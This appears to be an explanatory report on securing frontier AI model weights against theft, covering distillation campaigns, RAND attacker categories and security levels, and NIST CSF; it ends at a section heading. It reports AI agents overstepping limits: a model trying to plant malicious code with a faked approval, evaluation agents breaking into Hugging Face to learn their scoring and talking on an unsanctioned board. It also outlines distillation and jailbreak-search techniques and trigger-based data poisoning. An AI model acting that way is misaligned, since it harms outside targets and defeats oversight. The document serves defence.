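# Protecting Frontier AI Model Weights from Theft: Applying NIST CSF and ISO 27001 and Giving Regulators Secure Access

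## What model weights are and why they are worth stealing

Model weights are the numbers a developer obtains by training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A computer needs them, along with the model's architecture, to run the model. The developer keeps the weights as a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. Protecting weights is a branch of information security that developed around frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. Developers protect weights partly with general security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO 27001, and partly with controls specific to weights. Regulators and outside evaluators have good reasons to examine a model closely, but every new way for them to reach the weights is also a possible way for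 someone else to steal them.

### How training makes the weights and where the copies sit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The architecture specifies which operations make up that calculation, their order, and their size. The weights are the numbers used in those operations, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

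Training sets those quantities. They start as random numbers, so the model's output is gibberish at first. The training program feeds in a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, computes whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Later rounds use rated answers and practice tasks to turn the text predictor into an assistant that can write software or decline a dangerous request. Those rounds alter the same weights, so the finished file contains the result of every stage.

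A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The American research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that frontier models were terabytes in size and expected them to grow substantially.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, requires loading its weights into the memory of the processors, and one copy of a large model spans dozens of them. A developer with many customers runs many copies at once, often on a cloud company's machines. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the developer's weights are therefore at most as secure as its computing providers. Customers never receive the weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which takes in a prompt and returns an output, and the developer's software can screen, record or refuse whatever passes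 through it.

A developer has other secrets, such as its training data and source code, but RAND singled out the weights partly because they bring together everything expensive about a model, and partly because they are easier to defend. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many staff have to know it. Training data often comes from public sources. Weights are bulky, and most of the people and programs that use them don't need to read the file itself.

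### What a thief gains

A rival needs data, computing power and accumulated improvements in method to reproduce a frontier model from scratch. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

The developer also cannot monitor how a stolen copy is used or close the thief's account. Some of a model's safeguards are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse, and a person who holds the weights can train it away. The rest are separate software that runs on the developer's servers and is not copied with the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. Fable 5 is on general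 sale behind a broad set of classifiers, programs that screen traffic and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has narrower blocking, and only invited organisations may use it. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without any classifiers.

A test in July 2026 gives some idea of what such a model can do without its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran one challenge 122 times across several models, with the usual safeguards removed and internet access granted on purpose. According to the same commentary, a model acted against real targets on the live internet in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious, the model tried to plant a hidden malicious program in an open-source project. It included the program in a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for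 the change. Real targets were involved by mistake, and the evaluators meant no harm, but a thief might use the model to cause harm deliberately.

Stolen weights can also help an attacker find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) for the developer's live service. Through an API, the attacker has to guess which prompts will work, and the developer may log each attempt. With the weights on their own machines, the attacker can compute how each change to a prompt shifts the model's answer, use a program to search for prompts that work, and test them in private for as long as necessary. The successful prompts may then work on the live service, although its separate classifiers remain an obstacle, and the attacker can't use the stolen weights to practice evading them.

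### What training costs and what a stolen copy costs to run

In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the estimate for GPT-4 by the same method. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued.

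The final training run also accounts for a minority of what developers spend on computing for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers for which they could estimate both the total and the cost of final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A thief who takes the weights benefits from most of that spending, because the experiments determined how the developer made the final model, though the weights hold no record of which ideas failed. Current totals are larger. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion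 in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing puts that expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, a sum that covers more than training.

Suppose someone copies the two-terabyte model described above. A ten-gigabit connection running at full speed can transfer it in under half an hour. A common data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 GPUs, and running the model on 32 leaves some room for working data. At the rental price Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, 32 GPUs cost $48 to $96 an hour, or about $420,000 to $840,000 for a year of continuous use. That is less than one per cent of the cost of a training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

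This is a rough estimate for a single copy, and a larger model or newer chips would change it. The cost also depends on how the thief plans to use the model. A company selling the stolen model to millions of people would need many GPUs and would pay for inference much as the owner does. An intelligence service or criminal group that wants the model for its own work would not have that expense.

### Why a theft is permanent

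A developer cannot disable stolen weights the way a company can disable a stolen password by changing it. The copy runs without contacting the developer, and it keeps all its abilities even if the developer trains a better model. The theft may also go unnoticed for some time, since the original file is still where it was.

RAND noted that by 2024 a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta shared it with approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks. The arguable case is a model from the French developer Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and attributed it to an employee of a customer with early access. Both companies later published the weights of other models, so they lost less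 than a secretive developer would lose today. The two cases matter for evaluators because the files seem to have leaked through people outside the company who had permission to hold them, without a break-in at the developer.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability without access to its weights. A developer sends a large set of questions to a capable "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to imitate them. The student needs far less computing power than it would to reach the same level without a teacher. Helen Toner told a US Senate committee in April 2026 that the large AI companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash series (Toner, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes authorised methods in which the teacher's owner can also train the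 student on the teacher's internal activations or probabilities.

The dispute is about distillation without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, made a similar accusation, saying that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

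On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made the complaint in a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. Distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the usual spending on research, computing and electricity, according to the agencies' summary in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of data obtained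 through distillation.

The agencies were more careful about the role of the Chinese state. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that the government directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

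The same month Anthropic published its own counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
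| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they do not show whose activity was most intense. DeepSeek's averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average. All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. The government's list overlaps heavily with Anthropic's, though the agencies may have relied in part on the same data. The two accounts do not quite match on Fable. Anthropic describes only a failed attempt by Zhipu, while the agencies say that Moonshot distilled the model.

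The distillers most wanted the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write its reasoning in the visible reply. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved an encoded reference to the hidden reasoning, opened a new session, and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Both companies had also been forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and Moonshot trained on some of the replies.

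A student model only approximates its teacher, and its developer still has to pay for training. Like a stolen copy, however, it can lack the original's safeguards. In its February disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic said distilled models were unlikely to keep those safeguards, and by September it was saying that the safeguards do not transfer. A distiller can reach only what a developer offers to customers. Anthropic reported no attempts on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. A thief who had the weights of such a model could distil it at leisure, with full access to its reasoning and internal probabilities.

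According to the blog commentary on Anthropic's August risk report, the company therefore expects tighter customer checks and anti-distillation measures to make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive, because they make it more expensive to obtain a model's abilities through the API.

There is some evidence that distillers do respond to obstacles in this way. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities. According to Anthropic, when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. But they only moved from one API to another, and no published case shows a blocked distiller going on to steal weights. Breaking into a data centre takes different skills from running fake accounts and carries different penalties. With 151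 million exchanges in three months, distillation through the API was also evidently still possible. The argument is therefore best read as a forecast, which will matter more as API defences improve, and chiefly for companies that could call on a state's hackers.

### Whether theft still pays when open models are close behind

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. If these open-weight models are nearly as good as the secret ones, stealing a secret one seems like a lot of effort for a few months' advantage. The gap seems to be narrowing, which researchers attribute to China's embrace of open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). According to the August commentary, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is already as capable as Mythos 5.

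Many would-be thieves have no good reason to steal a frontier model, because free models already meet their needs. A fraud ring that wants to write phishing messages with a model that no developer monitors can download one today. Stealing an older model also makes little sense once a free one outperforms it.

It is weaker for the newest models, because the comparison usually covers only publicly known ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", which is stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation and has no plans to release it. It is hard to say how much stronger Model 2 is. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), picks out two measurements that differ on the size of the gap. On a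 test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a general index of capability, Model 2 was ahead by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, which he suspects is an underestimate. He also thinks that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad". The model has no open-weight release, and no API offers it for distillation.

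The value of a short lead is easiest to see in cyber capabilities. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had the model. Axios reported that OpenAI likewise slowed the release of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Astra has since been released to the public, which shows how short such delays can be. These delays help defenders only while attackers lack the model. If an attacker steals it in the first week, defenders lose their head start, and the release of an equally capable open model six months later does not restore it.

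A months-long lead is also more valuable to a rival developer now that the best models help build their successors. Axios reported that Anthropic sees signs that its models' ability to do AI research and development is accelerating. A competitor with a stolen copy could immediately use it for the same work.

If the American agencies are right that distillation is central to how the Chinese companies build their models, open-weight models are close behind partly because their makers have distilled the secret ones, and effective defences could widen the gap again. The evidence for this is incomplete. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of its computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies.

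The value of a stolen model therefore depends heavily on its age. It is highest before release, when the developer's staff are already using the model but nobody outside can buy it, and it falls as open models catch up. Protection therefore has to begin before launch day. The thieves with the most to gain are those who need something better than an older free model, above all states and rival developers, and they also have the most resources for breaking in.

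## Deciding which attackers to defend against

A threat model is a developer's written account of who might steal its weights, how they might do it, and which of them its defences must stop. The choice of attackers matters because stopping amateurs costs little, while stopping an intelligence service changes how the whole company works. To build a threat model for weights, the developer lists the assets and every place a copy is stored, the possible attackers, and the routes they could use, then chooses the level of attacker to stop.

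Larkmoor, an invented developer, has one frontier model, whose weights fill a single two-terabyte file. It owns two data centres and rents a third from a cloud company. Forty people have access to the weights.

### Finding every copy

The model's weights soon exist in many copies. Larkmoor's training program saves snapshots as it runs, so nearly finished versions are stored alongside the final one. Each data centre keeps one copy on disk and others in GPU memory, and there are also backups. Researchers make altered copies for their experiments, and engineers may make a compressed copy that stores each weight in one byte instead of two, which halves the amount of data a thief has to move.

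RAND named five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, internal use by staff, service to customers through an API, and "on-premises deployment", in which another organisation runs the model itself. Larkmoor has the first four, and would add the fifth as soon as it sent a copy to a customer or an evaluator. The list works well as a checklist because a thief needs only one copy, so a forgotten one can undo the protection of all the others.

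The inventory also has to cover people. The 40 people Larkmoor counted include the administrators who could grant themselves access, a group that is easy to miss in such counts. They don't include the cloud company's technicians, who belong in the threat model as a supplier's staff because they work beside machines that hold the weights.

### Five categories of attacker

In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, with help from 32 experts it interviewed. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were government security specialists in national security, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier developers, and two specialised in insider threats. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,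 2026), a later RAND report, uses the same category definitions.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
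| OC4 | 100, with skills in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, some with knowledge years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

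Each category describes the size of a single operation, and one organisation can run operations of several sizes. RAND's experts thought the most capable countries could mount an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but an OC5 operation only a handful of times. A developer therefore has to consider both whether a state would want its weights and how highly the state would prioritise stealing them.

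RAND's OC3 category includes both a ten-person criminal team and a single unhappy researcher because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The researcher has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has the access that the criminals would spend months trying to get.

Insider risk grows with the number of people who have access, since any of them might help a thief for money, under blackmail or out of anger. If, for illustration, each person has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 4% with 40 people and about 33% with 400. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

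### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or routes to stealing model weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that are not public.

| Category | Vectors | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws, from old ones that the victim never fixed to zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about |
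| Compromising credentials | 4 | Taking over a legitimate user's password or permissions |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Using a misconfigured system, a less secure copy or a less secure entrance |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking machine-learning software, or reproducing a model from its outputs |
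| Access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, reaching isolated networks, or picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier's product, code or staff |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure on the organisation, or access that it has approved |

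Theft through approved access is easy to overlook because nobody breaks in. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks happened this way, and an outside evaluator would also have approved access.

Real attacks usually combine several vectors, and the first may be far from the target. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. In another case, attackers put spyware on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Larkmoor's threat model therefore has to include the phones and home computers of 40 people. Spending more on one category of vector also does not close a gap in another. Even if Larkmoor fixed every software flaw within an hour, it could still lose the weights to a bribed administrator.

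### Intrusions and insiders in 2026

Three cases from 2026 involved routes on RAND's lists. None is known to have reached model weights.

In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. The company had found the device on September 30, plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Camera footage showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, about half a dozen times that month. A camera OpenAI then put in the room recorded him checking behind the television. He had also used a workplace tool to ask about the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty,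 according to a November report by the Chinese news outlet Ifeng. The criminal complaint does not explain what he meant to do with the recordings.

The same month, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents used flaws in administration and sales programs to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it had not touched weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access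 the same day, and that Cathedral was exaggerating the national security implications.

It is debatable whether RAND would count this as a successful step towards the weights. Under its rules, the attacker has to get closer to the weights, so running code on a random company computer with no useful permissions is not enough. Salary records don't give an attacker access to servers, but a spy can learn from internal messages who works on what and who is unhappy, which is useful for attacks that go through employees.

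An attack can come through a supplier's staff as well as its software. In 2026, contractors at one of Anthropic's vendors obtained an Anthropic API key. An API key gives no access to the weights file, so it is more useful to someone who wants to distil a model or use it without permission.

### Models as possible attackers

All five of RAND's categories describe people, but developers now have to count their own models as possible attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents' main motive for the break-in seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. An agent that breaks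 into an outside company for such a reason might also break into a server that holds weights.

In a threat model, an AI agent resembles an insider because it works inside the developer's network, often with permission to run code. If each of Larkmoor's 40 people runs ten agents that inherit their permissions, there are 400 more users to monitor, all with the same tendencies and weaknesses because they run on the same model.

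An agent can cause a leak without attacking anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an internal coding assistant with broad access can reveal restricted information to an employee who isn't authorized to see it. An outsider might also tamper with training data so that the finished model collects or leaks secrets when a particular trigger appears. Security staff at frontier companies told the researchers that both risks were a growing concern.

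### What the feasibility scores mean

RAND scored how feasible each attack vector is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation using that vector is to succeed, and also reflects whether the attackers would accept the cost and risk. RAND assumed that the attacker is the most capable group in its category and that the target is an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. If a vector is specifically meant to defeat a particular defence, RAND assumed that the company has that defence.

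Larkmoor can't treat the scores as estimates of its own risk, since it presumably has better defences than the average company. It also has to allow for repeated attempts. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds.

The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them its provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops to debate the scores in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some replied with ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's judgement of the central opinion, not calculated averages. When a known case contradicted an expert's view that something was infeasible, RAND relied on the case.

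This is a sensible way to pool knowledge, but nobody has tested the scores against a record of successful and failed attacks on weights, because no such record exists. The experts' views were closest on ordinary digital intrusion and on attackers up to OC3, where a frontier developer least needs their help. They differed widely on OC4 and OC5, and on spying, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. On AI-specific attacks, they agreed mainly that nobody knew the answer.

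RAND suspected that the scores were too low. State operations often go undetected for years, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public. People also tend to overestimate what an attack would cost a state, which may already have the tools from an earlier operation. But many of the people behind the estimates work in security, an industry that gets more business when clients feel threatened. One co-author, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of Irregular, according to the company's *Securing AI Model Weights*. This is a reason to check the estimates, though it hardly shows that they are too high, and RAND had public evidence that most of the vectors had been used in real attacks.

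The scores are most useful for finding gaps in defenses and much less useful for calculating the odds of a theft. If Larkmoor has no defense against an attack vector that experts rate as feasible for criminals, it has a problem whether the right score is 3 or 4.

### How AI-assisted hacking changes the estimates

RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents let attackers achieve more with the same resources. Cathedral's agents took less than twelve hours to enter the business systems of a company with a large security budget, while an attacker in RAND's OC2 category has weeks. But the twelve hours exclude the time Cathedral's staff spent building the agents, so the case does not show that an amateur could do the same.

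Models can also take over entire attack routes from human attackers. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, a model tried to plant a malicious program in an open-source project, which RAND would class as a supply chain attack.

AI agents probably help attackers more with some routes than with others. A lone hacker differs from a ten-person criminal team largely in skilled labour, which agents can supply. They can't provide legal cover, access to a telephone network or a friend on the research team. The scores for OC1 and OC2 on digital routes are therefore the most likely to be outdated and too low, while those for bribery and break-ins have probably changed less. Agents also reduce the work each attempt takes. Twenty attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, were once a serious commitment for a small group but may now take a few days.

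The newer RAND report keeps the 2024 definitions of the five categories and relies heavily on a workshop held in May 2025, well before the cases above, so it does not settle the matter. Defenders have the same tools, and OpenAI said it used its own models to work out where the hidden recorder came from and who planted it. But until someone repeats the exercise taking current agents into account, a cautious developer could treat OC2 attackers as OC3 on digital routes.

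### Choosing the level of attacker to stop

RAND matched each category of attacker with a security level. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs (OC1), and an SL2 system can likely thwart most professional attackers who are opportunistic or make only a moderate effort (OC2). An SL3 system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3), and an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4). RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, saying that a developer "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions (OC5).

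RAND used the scores to help assign measures to levels. It generally put a measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the vector the measure is meant to stop, then adjusted the result with its experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a developer that has only worried about criminals may never have considered those vectors.

SL2 consists mostly of good industry practice, but its threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that meets SL2 can therefore be less well protected than it thinks. RAND wrote in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker,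 while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The security level a model needs depends on who would gain from having it, and RAND does not prescribe a level for any model. Larkmoor's model is at the frontier, so states and rival developers have the most to gain. Rivals that use industrial spies fall under OC3 and most state operations under OC4, so Larkmoor sets SL4 as its target. SL2 might be enough to protect the company's ordinary business if the model were no better than one that anyone can download. Larkmoor leaves SL5 for a future model that a state might rank among its few top priorities.

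Larkmoor can't go straight to SL4, because each level includes all the measures of the levels below. RAND advises developers to make one level work well before investing in the next, but says a developer in a hurry may have to start the slowest parts of a higher level early. Larkmoor decides to begin SL4's changes to hardware and buildings while working toward SL3. The deadline for both is the day training produces weights worth stealing, not the launch date.

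### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include new architectures, ways to improve a model after its main training, and tricks for running it faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

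Stolen weights give a thief one model that can be used immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using the method takes chips, data and engineers, but a group without them could still sell it to someone who has them.

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Valuable ideas are not reliably bigger or harder to explain than minor ones. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. Outsiders can also infer some ideas from how a product behaves.

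A small recorder like the one hidden at OpenAI can hold days of meetings, because an hour of clear speech takes up less than 60 megabytes. It could not hold Larkmoor's weights, but the recorded meetings might explain how Larkmoor trained them.

The 2026 report lists 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and the tampering with training data described above. The first four categories in RAND's 2024 list, which cover conventional digital intrusion, shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while the category for access to data or networks grows from three to nine. Some of this change is regrouping, but the workshop's participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious threat. They also thought several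 routes were feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

Prosecutors have already brought insider cases involving secrets of this broader kind. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* that a grand jury had indicted three engineers on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies. The office alleges that they moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran.

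The report sets five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five categories of attacker. These supplement the security levels for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the ideas behind them. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 makes the compartments formal and adds a program to detect insider threats, and ISL4 uses encryption to keep the compartments separate. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, and measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. These rules would slow research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

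The evidence for these levels is thinner than for the 2024 ones. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person. RAND converted their yes-or-no answers on feasibility to a five-point scale, so a middling score may mean only that half of them said yes. Most experts with an intelligence background thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

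A developer can choose different levels for its weights and its ideas. Larkmoor keeps SL4 as the target for its weights but settles for ISL3 for its ideas, because it doubts that its researchers could work well under ISL4. It will have to make the same distinction when outside evaluators arrive. It can let them study the model closely and still make sure they don't leave with two terabytes of data, but it can't make them forget what they learned about how the model works.

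## Applying the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to model weights

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary list of results that an organisation's security programme should achieve. NIST published the current version, CSF 2.0, in 2024. It is meant for any organisation and does not mention model weights. A developer that has already decided which attackers to stop can use it to turn that decision into a list of tasks.

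### Functions, profiles and tiers

CSF 2.0 has six functions, which are divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. Each subcategory has a code and briefly states one outcome. For example, RS.MI-01, in the incident mitigation category of the Respond function, reads "Incidents are contained".

| Function | Purpose | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern (GV) | Set strategy, responsibilities and policy | Organisational context; risk management strategy; roles and authorities; policy; oversight; supply chain | 31 |
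| Identify (ID) | Understand what the organisation has and what threatens it | Asset management; risk assessment; improvement | 21 |
| Protect (PR) | Put safeguards in place | Identity and access; training; data security; platform security; infrastructure resilience | 22 |
| Detect (DE) | Find and analyse possible attacks | Continuous monitoring; adverse event analysis | 11 |
| Respond (RS) | Act on an incident | Incident management; analysis; reporting and communication; mitigation | 13 |
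| Recover (RC) | Restore what the incident damaged | Recovery plan execution; recovery communication | 8 |

An organisation applies the list by writing a current profile, which records the outcomes it achieves and how well, and a target profile, which records the outcomes it wants to achieve. It then turns the differences into an action plan and updates both profiles as the work proceeds.

CSF 2.0 also has four tiers, which describe how thoroughly an organisation manages security risk. At Tier 1 (Partial), a company deals with risks case by case. At Tier 2 (Risk Informed), managers have approved sound practices, but parts of the company may not follow them. At Tier 3 (Repeatable), the practices are formal policy that the whole company applies and regularly updates. At Tier 4 (Adaptive), the company also changes its practices as threats change, using lessons from past incidents and forecasts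 of new ones. Larkmoor is at Tier 2, because its security team has good rules for the weights but some research groups have their own rules.

The tiers describe how rigorously a company manages cybersecurity risk, whereas RAND's security levels describe how capable an attacker its defenses can stop. A Tier 4 company could carefully study the risk that a foreign state will steal its weights and decide to accept that risk, leaving the weights vulnerable to theft by that state.

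NIST also writes community profiles, which suggest priorities for organisations with shared interests, including those in manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) is a preliminary draft of one for AI. It covers all 106 subcategories and adds advice where AI changes the work.

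### Owners and suppliers

Under Govern, Larkmoor first decides who is accountable for the weights. If the heads of research and security share accountability, the head of research will usually want more people to have access, and the head of security may have no power to refuse. The accountable person therefore needs a budget and the authority to block a transfer or delay a training run. Megas and colleagues add that a human must be responsible for the actions of each AI system, so Larkmoor also assigns a named owner to every agent.

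The company also writes down how much risk it accepts. The statement needs to be specific enough to settle an argument about whether to spend $20 million on new servers, which a promise to take security seriously would not do. Larkmoor therefore names RAND's SL4 as its target and accepts that a state's top-priority operation might succeed. The board reviews the statement twice a year because attackers' abilities are changing quickly.

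Ten of Govern's 31 subcategories concern suppliers. Larkmoor ranks its suppliers by what they could access and puts its cloud company first. Their contract has to specify which technicians may enter the server room, who holds the encryption keys, how soon the company must report an incident, and what happens to the disks when the contract ends. Megas and colleagues give supplier risk a high priority for AI systems, though they think the usual methods of managing it still work. An outside evaluator is also a third party under these subcategories, so Larkmoor would have to ask it similar questions.

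### Recording every copy

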